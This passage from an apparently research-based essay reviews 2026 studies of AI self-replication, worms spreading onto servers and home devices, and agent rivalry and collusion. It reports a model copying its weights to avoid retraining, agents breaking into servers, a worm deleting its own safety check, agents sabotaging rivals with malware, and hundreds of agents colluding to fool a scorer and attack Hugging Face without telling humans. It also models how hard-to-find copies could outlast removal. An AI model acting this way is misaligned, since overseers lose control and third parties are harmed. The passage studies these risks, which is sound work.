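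Other evidence also suggests that agents copy themselves when their situation gives them a reason to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on Claude 3 Opus. After training on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, the model copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although the ability it measured rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

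### The rise from 6% to 81%

Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade removed some of the help the Fudan agents had received. Their agents had to break into another server before copying anything onto it. The researchers told them to do this, gave them the server's address, and had placed a single, fairly simple weakness in it. They tested ten models and counted a run as a success if a copied model on the second server answered requests.

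| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
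| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The widely reported rise from 6% to 81% is between Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later. The increase is much too large to be due to chance. With this many runs, the true rates are probably between about 2% and 18% for the older model and between 65% and 90% for the newer one.

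But neither model copied itself. Anthropic keeps the Claude models' weights on its own servers, so the researchers supplied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and the agents installed those. The 81% is therefore how often Claude Opus 4.6, when it agreed to try, broke into a weak server and got another company's model running on it. The GPT models did the same task. Only the four Qwen models had to copy their own weights. Three managed it at least once, and the best, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33% of the runs it didn't refuse.

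The newer models improved mainly at the long work that followed the break-in, moving a very large file and making unfamiliar software run. All three Claude models gained full control of the server in at least 97% of the runs they didn't refuse. But Claude Opus 4 moved the weights across in only 22% of runs, compared with 86% for Opus 4.5 and 97% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 usually failed later, when it tried to get the model to answer.

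Leaving out refusals makes sense in a test of ability. The refusals were also inconsistent and depended on the wording of the request. But refusals matter for predicting what would happen if an agent received such an instruction only once, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time.

### From one copy to a chain

A lineage persists only if its copies can make copies. Air and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. After a successful replication, they saved the server's state, started the copy from it and gave the copy a new target. Excluding refusals, the success rate was 19% for the original agent, 9% for copies in the second round and 6% for copies in the third. At these rates, with one attempt at each stage, all three stages would succeed about once in 1,000 tries.

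The copies gained full control of the target in 94% of runs in the second round and 96% in the third, compared with 64% for the original agent. More of their failures came later, while moving the weights and starting the model. The targets also differed from round to round, so the falling overall success rate is not evidence that copies deteriorate.

Such a population's growth rate depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate. At 6%, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to produce one working successor. If defenders usually remove copies before they make that many attempts, the lineage dies out.

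Palisade's researchers also ran a chain without saved states. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. Each copy received the original prompt from its parent. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy was still working. This demonstration comes closest to meeting all four conditions, although its targets were weak. It was a single successful chain, so it doesn't provide a success rate.

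In June 2026, Guan and colleagues described a computer worm that produced much longer chains of copies. A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. They designed theirs to spread, using one open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor. They released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 machines and left it alone for seven days each time. Unlike Palisade's agents, it had to find its own targets. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. The average run reached about five generations, and the longest reached seven.

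Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, but other copies kept trying the machines where earlier attempts had failed. The agents often made errors when installing themselves unaided, so the researchers wrote tools to package the code, install the necessary software and start the copy. With these tools, the agents replicated on 88% of the machines they had taken over. The worm was still slow compared with ordinary malware, taking about five days to reach half the network.

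In the main runs, the copies contained the agent's code but not its model. They all sent their requests to a shared pool of 30 graphics processors outside the test network, so they did not meet the third condition. The researchers tested full copying separately on five machines that were meant to have graphics processors, and supplied the administrator access. The agent got a working model and a new copy of itself running in 22 of 32 attempts, or 69%. Copying only the code worked in 30 of the 32. Copying went on for many more generations in the worm study than in Palisade's, but the worm's copies depended on a common model, whereas Palisade's were independent.

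### Weak targets and human accomplices

O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, pointed out that Palisade's servers contained deliberately placed weaknesses. He added that malware has copied itself for decades, but that as far as he knew nobody had done it in the wild with a locally run language model.

The worm study did not answer this objection. Its network had weaknesses common in real companies, including three that became public after the model's training ended, but every machine had at least one and none ran active defences. Guan and colleagues say they tested how well the agent could reason about weak machines, not whether it could find them in a well-protected network or stay on them while someone was looking for it. Real networks would slow these systems down, probably by a lot. The worm also used a small model from 2025, and the strongest models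 in Palisade's tests came out in February and March 2026, so the measured rates are a poor guide to how the best models of late 2026 would do.

Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable graphics processors. Their largest Qwen model has about 119 gigabytes of weights and needs two high-end processors to run, though the smaller models need only one.

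Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about AI escaping on its own than about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks. Criminal use may be the more likely danger, but the evolutionary argument is still relevant to it. A criminal who released a self-copying agent would choose the first version but have little control over which copies survived. The criminal would have created an ecosystem, a setting in which Boudry and Friederich accept that selfishness could evolve.

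### Identical copies do not evolve

None of these studies tested whether self-copying AI would evolve. They counted copies, but did not measure whether the copies differed in heritable ways or whether some kinds left more successors than others. If every agent has the same traits, the selection term in the Price equation is zero, however large the population is.

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, draws the same conclusion about exact copies of a model's weights. Hintze therefore looked for other forms of replication that would allow evolution, mostly using tiny language models. In one experiment, each model wrote out a program that copied its weights with a few random changes. The models that scored best in a simple game of catching falling blocks left the most offspring. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations.

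The average score of the working models rose only from 50% to between 57% and 60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because mutations kept breaking the copying program. Twelve others survived because a mutation disabled the line of code that made mutations. Their descendants then copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving, because selection for reliable copying had removed the variation that further selection would need.

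A model can also replicate by teaching a new model, but much of the parent's knowledge is lost. Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, train a new model from scratch on text that Qwen had written. After two billion tokens, or pieces of words, and about two days on a powerful graphics processor, the new model beat guessing on standard tests by about a third as much as its parent did. Hintze concludes that a large model can't yet replicate this way at a realistic cost. A more promising route would be to copy the model's weights exactly and then train the copy on texts that its descendants inherit and alter. Hintze did not test this and knows of nobody who has.

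These results concern weights. Scaffolds are much easier to change, as the self-rewriting coding agents showed. Palisade's copies differed somewhat in their settings and start-up files. The worm was not told to improve itself, but it sometimes edited its own code, and in several cases it removed a faulty safety check that had stopped its copies from starting. An edit like this could plausibly spread, since copies without the check can run on more machines. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to record which copies carried the edit, whether their successors inherited it, and how many successors each of them left.

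In one run, which they excluded from their results, Guan and colleagues accidentally packaged the test network's administrator passwords with the worm. The worm found the passwords and shared them among its active copies, and the number of copies rose sharply. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the copies but missed one. It still had the passwords and passed them to its new copies, and the worm spread through the network again. The passwords passed to new copies (heredity) and between existing ones (horizontal transmission), but this wasn't selection, because all the copies shared the same advantage.

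## Anthropic's 2026 study of AI spreading across home devices

The agents in Palisade's tests needed servers with powerful graphics processors, and the researchers thought finding vulnerable ones was probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. On 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for risky behaviour, published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They studied whether AI could spread through household gadgets instead, and concluded that small models "may be months away" from being able to replicate on devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes.

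Such a replicator would be slow, but switching off a single data centre would not stop it. It would also have many devices to infect. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, gives the example of Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that infected more than two million machines, most of them off-brand TV boxes.

### Three experiments

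The first experiment tested whether a small model could get inference running on unfamiliar hardware, meaning that a model's weights load and produce output. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on eight of the nine types of hardware the researchers tried. Ordinary malware usually works only on the kinds of device its author prepared it for, so this ability could expose devices that nobody had planned to attack.

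The second experiment tested whether cheap hardware can run a useful model. The researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory each, for about $55 apiece (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). No single box could hold Google's Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, so they split it across the boxes. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 100-word paragraph takes about six minutes. The researchers split the model themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether an AI system could do this on its own.

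In the third experiment, the researchers put an AI worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices, with a firewall around the network. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and set up a working AI model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the whole process, though Zhou and Freeman say that models stronger than GLM-5.2 can also do it. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer managed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. With only five trials, GLM-5.2's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

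The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports two limits that Zhou and Freeman stated. The simulated devices had an open port that required no login, so the result is an upper bound on success against real devices. GLM-5.2 always ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it. The worm's copies therefore still depended on a model running elsewhere, as they did in the main runs of Guan and colleagues' worm study.

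The experiments therefore didn't show any model that could both complete the process and run on the devices it was spreading to. The model that ran on the TV boxes belongs to the class of smaller models that couldn't complete the process.

Zhou and Freeman expect this gap to narrow quickly. They measured how fast small open-weight models had improved and calculated that, at the same rate, one would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They call this a rough estimate, and it applies only to the simplified test, with its open devices. They say only that small replicators carrying their own weights "may be possible soon after". A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes even if each weight is stored in four bits, so it would still have to be split across several TV boxes.

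### Kurtzer and other critics

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, "and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline." According to Nolan, Kurtzer argued that the researchers' own testing software launched the AI programs, and that the researchers told the programs to spread and left the target machines open.

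The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology site The Register raised similar objections, according to The Dispute Index. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and took the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what AI can do.

Kurtzer is right that nobody in the study observed a complete self-replicating system. Zhou and Freeman had already conceded this, writing "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). The disagreement is mostly about how much we can learn about the whole system from testing its parts separately. The UK AI Security Institute's early tests had the same weakness.

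His other two objections matter less for the argument from selection. A worm still spreads even if it does so because somebody told it to. The missing hacking step is a serious gap in the experiment, but ordinary malware already breaks into millions of these devices. Other researchers have also tested that step, and Palisade's agents broke into servers themselves, although through weaknesses the researchers had planted. It is harder to show that a model small enough to run on the devices can do everything else.

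Anthropic also has a commercial interest in warning about open-weight models, because they compete with its own. That is a reason to want other researchers to repeat the tests, and the hardware for the second test costs only about $825.

Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, called the threat "less novel than it seems". The spreading itself is not new, since worms such as Mirai were infecting home devices a decade ago. Unlike those worms, an AI worm could work out a new approach when it met an unfamiliar device. Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report arguing that the difficulties the experiment revealed temper the warning, but that the results still raise concerns.

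Eight days after Anthropic's post, Saxton tested a much smaller model at home. He ran the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on a cheap computer with 4 gigabytes of memory that already controlled some of his lights. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. The model followed the rules, but it then reported switching on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. This was one informal trial of an old model, but it illustrates how far the models that fit easily on one cheap device are from managing a long technical job.

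### When a population of copies grows

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. Whether the population would grow also depends on how fast people remove copies.

Suppose that the number of infected devices would double every $T_c$ days if nobody removed any, and that removals would halve it every $T_r$ days if no new copies appeared. If both rates stay constant, the population doubles every $T$ days, where

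$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{1}{T_c} - \frac{1}{T_r}$$

If copying alone would double the population every 5 days and the removal half-life is 10 days, the right-hand side is 1/5 − 1/10 = 1/10, so the population doubles every 10 days. Going from 100 devices to 100,000 takes just under ten doublings, or about 100 days. The table shows the results for other removal half-lives at the same copying rate.

| Removal half-life | Number of infected devices | Time from 100 to 100,000 |
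|---|---|---|
| No removal | doubles every 5 days | 50 days |
| 20 days | doubles every 6.7 days | 66 days |
| 10 days | doubles every 10 days | 100 days |
| 7 days | doubles every 17.5 days | 174 days |
| 5 days | stays the same | never |
| 4 days | halves every 20 days | never |

Defenders can stop the AI from spreading by removing copies faster than new ones appear, even if they don't find every copy. Small improvements matter most when removal is already almost as fast as copying. Cutting a copy's half-life from 20 days to 10 delays the spread to the 100,000th device by about a month, while cutting it from 7 days to 5 stops growth.

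Chance also matters while there are few copies. With a doubling time of 5 days and a removal half-life of 10, each copy is twice as likely to make another copy next as to be removed. A population that starts on one device has an even chance of dying out, because all the early copies may be removed before they reproduce. If it starts on ten devices, the chance is only about one in a thousand. An accidental release might therefore die out, but someone releasing a worm on purpose could easily start with enough copies to make that unlikely.

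### How fast copying and removal would be

Copying would be slow mainly because the devices are slow. Stanciuc reports that each copy would probably take a day or more. At 0.39 tokens a second, a group of TV boxes generates about 34,000 tokens a day. If finding a device and setting up a copy took 50,000 tokens, generating them would take about 36 hours, not counting failed attempts.

Failures could matter even more than speed. The third experiment used an open port, which removed one of the main causes of failure. If only a quarter as many attempts succeeded against real devices, a doubling time of 5 days would become 20 days, and the population would grow only if the removal half-life were longer than that.

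Removal depends on whether anybody notices the infection. Internet providers could detect a spreading model because it would send very large files between devices that don't normally communicate, and Zhou and Freeman suggest that providers could then quarantine infected customers. At four bits per weight, the 26-billion-parameter model is about 13 gigabytes, which would take almost three hours to upload over a home connection at 10 megabits a second. But few people check a TV box for malware while it still works. The size of Kimwolf suggests that ordinary malware can stay on such devices for a long time.

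Defenders could also automate the search. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, expects the internet to become something like an ecology of attacking and defending agents, in which people may need to release their own agents as "white blood cells". These might greatly shorten the removal half-life, but they would add to the number of agents running on other people's devices.

A model that needs several devices is much easier to remove than the simple calculation suggests. Suppose each TV box has a removal half-life of 10 days and a model needs all 15 boxes to work. Losing any one of them stops the model, so the half-life of the group is 10 days divided by 15, or 16 hours, which is less time than it would take to make one copy. Spare boxes holding duplicate pieces would help, but each group would then need more devices and send more data. A model that fits on one device avoids the problem, so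 progress in very small models matters more here than progress at 30 billion parameters.

### METR on income, hardware and shutdown

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, a 2024 post by the evaluation group METR, had considered a more capable kind of replicator, AI agents that multiply and acquire resources outside anyone's control. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of such agents. METR still gave lower priority to a test threshold specific to this threat, because it preferred to measure general autonomy and the ability to adapt, which also matter for other dangers.

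Agents on rented hardware need an income. A copy that earns $40 a day but pays $50 a day for processors will run out of money, however good it is at installing itself. Agents might earn money by honest work, by fraud or in cruder ways. Live Science mentions that scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba described an experimental agent that got out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

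A worm on hijacked TV boxes doesn't pay to use them, so it can survive without earning anything, but it couldn't earn much by selling its work. If a small model's output sells for 40 cents per million tokens, 15 boxes produce about a cent's worth a day. The worm would struggle to buy better hardware unless it stole the money, so its growth would depend almost entirely on finding more weak devices.

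METR later studied agents inside AI companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and answered a detailed questionnaire. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, meaning copies running without the company's approval. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces the motive to training that rewards models for solving a problem by whatever means they can find. More computing power helps with many problems, so the motive need not be a desire to spread.

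Agents inside a company would have some of the best hardware, but the company owns it and can turn it off. TV boxes are much less powerful but harder to shut down. The 2024 analysis was about hardware between these extremes, good enough to run capable agents but hidden from the authorities. An agent would probably have to pay for such hardware, so it would again need an income.

### Where the mutations would come from

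Evolution requires heritable differences between the copies as well as growth in their number. These differences are unlikely to come from errors in copying the weights, since computers stay far below the error threshold. They are more likely to come from fitting a model onto different devices. A copy on a device with less memory might have to store its weights in fewer bits, which permanently loses information. If it passed on the compressed weights, its descendants would inherit the loss, and several rounds of this could produce lines that were smaller, faster and less capable. Copies that downloaded fresh weights from a public site would avoid this, but they would depend on a site whose operators could notice them.

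Most useful changes would probably be in the text and code around the model. Nolan reports that Zhou and Freeman also let small models write notes for later copies. First-generation copies succeeded at the setup task 45% of the time, and the best later generation succeeded 84% of the time. Luck may explain part of the difference, since 84% is the peak. The result is still direct evidence of heredity, because later copies did better thanks to what earlier copies had learned, without any change to the weights.

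The improvement isn't necessarily evidence of selection, though. If each generation adds to the notes it received, success can rise even when every copy leaves the same number of successors. In the Price equation, that change appears in the last term, not the covariance.

Better notes could still determine whether a population survives. If copying speed is proportional to success at the setup task, and copies double every 5 days at 45% success, they would double every 2.7 days at 84%. With a removal half-life of 4 days, the population at 45% would halve every 20 days, while the one at 84% would double about every 8. Defenders who measured the worm in its first weeks, before its notes improved, would have correctly concluded that it was dying out at the time.

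Removal can select for copies that are harder to find. Suppose 90 of 100 copies are conspicuous and 10 are quiet. Without removal, both kinds would double every 5 days, but removal has a half-life of 4 days for conspicuous copies and 10 days for quiet ones. After two weeks, the quiet copies are doubling every 10 days, even though the total has fallen to about 82 and removal appears to be working. After 60 days, there are about 640 quiet copies and only 11 conspicuous ones. This requires quietness to be heritable, which it could be if it came from a line in the worm's notes or code, but it doesn't require any copy to know that people are looking for it.

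Selection might also favour copies that carry no model of their own and send their queries to a model on a neighbouring device. Such copies are much smaller and can copy themselves much faster, like the parasites in Tierra that used their neighbours' copying code. The copies in Guan and colleagues' main runs worked roughly this way, but they were designed to. If variants like this appeared among home devices, they might crowd out the complete copies until too few models were left to answer their queries. Ordinary malware, which needs no model, would compete for the same devices and already has a large head start. This is all conjecture, but it is a reason to doubt that self-copying on poor hardware would favour intelligence.

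### Is there room for learning on slow devices?

Learning that changes the weights would be very hard for such a population. Stanciuc reports that a network as large as Kimwolf would have only about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or one chip for every 50,000 devices. Companies buy these chips by the thousand to train large models. The population that grew from 100 devices to 100,000 in 100 days would have the power of two chips, spread across homes with slow connections. To train together, the copies would have to exchange updates to billions of weights repeatedly. A smaller change to the weights might be possible, but the file traffic would make it easy to notice.

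Notes need almost no computing power, and a copy can pass them on in a fraction of a second. The model's ability to draw the right lesson and the number of chances it gets to try limit how much notes can help. Wrong notes spread as easily as right ones, and a weak model may be unable to tell them apart.

Selection among variants would be slower still. If a generation took 5 days, a variant with a 2% advantage that started as 1 in 1,000 would need nearly five years to reach half the population. With a 20% advantage it would need about six months, which is short enough for selection to matter if defenders had not removed the worm by then. New models and security updates would come out many times during those five years, so people would probably change the worm's environment faster than the worm could adapt through selection. The worm would be most likely to keep up if somebody released a new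 version with a better model, but then a person would again be choosing which variants spread.

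## Rivalry and cooperation among AI agents in 2026

The calculations about home devices treated copies of an AI as independent, but agents that share a network can also fight or help each other. Selection requires neither, so seeing agents fight or cooperate doesn't show whether selection is occurring. But a thousand agents that work together are harder to stop than a thousand that get in each other's way. In the summer of 2026, researchers described cases of both fighting and cooperation.

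### Three copies and one program

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, part of a series assessing dangers from the company's own models, describes a case in which agents sharing a workspace stopped rival agents' processes and tried to avoid being stopped themselves. An agent has to keep running to finish its work, so this doesn't show that the agents wanted to survive.

In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not to the workspace case. The report's definition of misalignment, quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), covers any computation that could affect a model's output and that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find clearly objectionable. Sabotaging a colleague's work could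 meet this definition even if the agent did not care about its own survival.

A controlled experiment gives a better idea of how often agents fight. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which also ran the study of home devices, based it on behaviour the company had seen in real use. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), each run used three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. The researchers told all three to rewrite a program on a fourth machine, each in a different language (Go, Rust or TypeScript). The agents did not know about each other at first. The team did 120 four-hour runs per model.

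Every model soon treated the others' interference as deliberate. The agents locked each other out of accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' processes, and disguised their own code as somebody else's. Anthropic describes some of this code as self-replicating malware. Only the malware copied itself, not the agent that wrote it, so this was not autonomous replication of an AI system.

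The conflict ended in a truce in 98% of Mythos 5 runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting out the others or with no resolution. Although more capable, the Mythos models often locked their rivals out before making peace. After many of the truces, agents removed their malicious code, apologized and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, though, they held a contest to find the best-performing language. The Rust agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and the losers abandoned the tasks their users had assigned.

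Anthropic suspects that the worst behaviour occurred because agents didn't consider what the other agents were trying to do. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating in order to follow their instructions.

Second-hand accounts get some of these details wrong. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) describes three groups of agents on one virtual machine. It also mentions similar findings that Dreadnode presented at the Black Hat security conference, but those came from separate work.

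### How 1,200 agents joined forces

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all installed software from the same internal store, and some found they could leave messages for each other there.

METR and the safety research group Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board by 13 July and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the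 rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Nobody had asked the agents to communicate or to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They didn't submit them because they believed the scoring system would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had got a flag the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't running that check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

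The investigators had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several motives. The investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Three to six agents considered telling a human what was going on, but none tried.

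The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because they come from simple searches of OpenAI's records. The findings about motive are less reliable because the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. Copies of that model had taken part, and the investigators noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They also couldn't run the research model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, which is why a commenter on the LessWrong page *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that nobody should call it independent.

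### Why copies might help each other

Some of the July agents risked their own tasks to help the group. Agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, and other agents recruited them. One recruiter argued that the agent it was recruiting had nothing to lose, because that agent had already seen its flag and would fail anyway, while the experiment's result could save hundreds of others.

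This resembles Hamilton's rule, on which Hendrycks bases his prediction that copies of an AI would be loyal to one another. Under that rule, helping spreads when relatedness times benefit exceeds cost ($rB > C$). Suppose an agent gives up a 2% chance of passing its task, and this raises the chances of 300 copies by 0.1 percentage points each. The total benefit is 0.3 and the cost is 0.02, so with $r = 1$ the sacrifice is worthwhile. It would not be worthwhile for an agent giving up a 50% chance of passing, because the cost would be 0.5. In July, one agent backed out of a risky experiment shortly before submitting its work because it judged the danger to its own task to be greater than the likely benefit.

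But Hamilton's rule is about which inherited traits spread, so its costs and benefits are counted in descendants, not test scores. The July agents had no descendants, so the rule can't explain where their helpfulness came from, even though some of them weighed costs and benefits in a similar way.

Relatedness is also narrower than overall similarity. What counts is whether those who receive the help are more likely than average to carry the trait that causes the helping. If a share $p$ of the population carries the trait, and a carrier's help goes to another carrier with probability $q$, then

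$$r = \frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

In a hypothetical population, every agent runs the same model, and half have an instruction in their memory files to help others. Each time an agent helps, it makes one fewer copy of itself and the recipient makes three more. If the helpers help whomever they meet, $q$ and $p$ are both 0.5 and $r$ is zero. Agents without the instruction receive just as much help and give up nothing, so the instruction becomes rarer, although all the agents have identical weights. If agents mostly meet others that inherited the same memory file, $q$ might be 0.8. Then $r$ is 0.6 and $rB$ is 1.8, which is more than the one copy a helper gives up, so the instruction spreads.

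Copies with identical weights have a relatedness ($r$) of 1 if the helpful trait is in the weights, other models are competing for the same resources, and the copies help only each other. Hendrycks's prediction fits that situation, but it fits much less well if the differences between agents are in their prompts and memories.

### Same weights, different goals

The three agents in each of Anthropic's runs fought even though they had identical weights. All three may have had the same general aim, to do what their user asked, but this aim led to conflict because each had different instructions. Similarly, two lawyers with the same training and professional ethics can represent opposite sides in court.

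The July agents also had different tasks, but one agent's success didn't prevent another's, and a way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. Whether agents cooperated therefore seems to have depended more on whether their tasks conflicted than on how closely the agents were related. The comparison is imperfect because different companies trained the models, and one researcher told the investigators that the July agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

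Agents can cooperate even when their instructions make them rivals. Anthropic had three to eight agents play competing sellers, each told to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. The sellers competed for customers, but they all gained from high prices, which the customers would have paid.

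Copies might also cooperate because each can expect the others to reason as it does. An agent that thinks "if I keep my promise, so will they" has a good reason to keep it. But reasoning alike can just as easily lead all the copies to the same bad choice. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. The agents could talk to each other, yet they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time.

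Even the July agents often got in each other's way. They ignored requests to leave shared files alone, and one accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 began posting cryptographic keys, which let an agent sign its messages so that others could check who had sent them. But Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any free-riding. Agents preferred work that would help their own tasks, but they didn't try to leave the common work to others.

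### Training and reasoning without selection

None of these agents descended from a line that had survived earlier fights or shutdowns. Their behavior therefore probably came from the other two routes to self-preservation, training and reasoning from goals.

The July agents' message board provides some evidence that agents' habit of leaving each other messages came from training. Agents had used an earlier board in the same software store, but OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July and erased every message. The next agents started work on the evening of 7 July and were leaving each other messages within a day. They can't have learned this from the old messages, so the tendency was probably in the model's weights. Several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had been improvising such boards since at least May, and OpenAI has said that this happened during training. If the boards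 helped agents score well, training could have strengthened the habit, but whether it did was outside the investigation's agreed scope.

Reasoning explains much of the rest. An agent that has an impossible task and believes a strict scorer will read its work has an obvious reason to find out how the scorer operates. Another commenter on the LessWrong page partly blamed ExploitGym, because impossible tasks are a well-known way to get agents to cheat.

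This explanation also fits the volunteers better than a general drive to survive does. Continuing to run is useful to an agent only while it can still achieve something, and agents that thought they had already failed were easier to persuade to end their runs. One agent with a large budget left hesitated, then concluded that it already had almost no chance of succeeding.

The truces in Anthropic's test probably have a similar origin. A LessWrong post about the study, also titled *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, asks whether Mythos 5's cooperation emerged by itself or Anthropic trained for it. Either way, the change appeared from one model to the next, and Anthropic decides which models to release.

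### When winning would lead to selection

Such episodes would count as selection only if the winners stayed in use longer or were copied more, and passed on whatever made them win. In Anthropic's test, an agent that locked out its rivals gained nothing beyond that run.

Suppose instead that a company always runs agents in random groups of three and gives the winner's memory file to the next three. At first, a tenth of the files make agents aggressive, and an aggressive agent always beats peaceful ones. After one round, 27% of the agents are aggressive, because 27% of the groups had at least one aggressive member. The share rises to 61% after two rounds and 94% after three. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting aggressive agents, because reusing the winners' files is enough to spread the aggression.

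The company could prevent this by discarding the files from any group in which a fight broke out. But it would have to notice about 70% of the fights just to keep the aggressive share at 10%. If it noticed half, the share would still rise to 16% in the first round.

After the incident, OpenAI deactivated its research model, encrypted it and blocked its own researchers from using it, which was closer to selection against this kind of cooperation. The attack therefore reduced the model's fitness to zero, unless later models are trained on data from it, which the investigators did not examine.

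The text on the message board came closer to evolving than the agents did. At least three agents seem to have found ways to falsify the recorded results of their own commands before another agent announced a method that spread. That agent had posted ready-made code for it, which at least two of the earlier agents apparently hadn't done. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox on the board never received a message in it. A second agent invented mailboxes independently a few hours later, and others copied the idea. These are only a few examples, and luck or timing may explain which versions spread. But the methods varied, agents copied some more than others, and the copies could outlast their authors. After 13 July, when most of the original agents had stopped running, a later group found the board and began signing its messages too.

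## The 2026 dispute over evolvable AI and proposals to control copying

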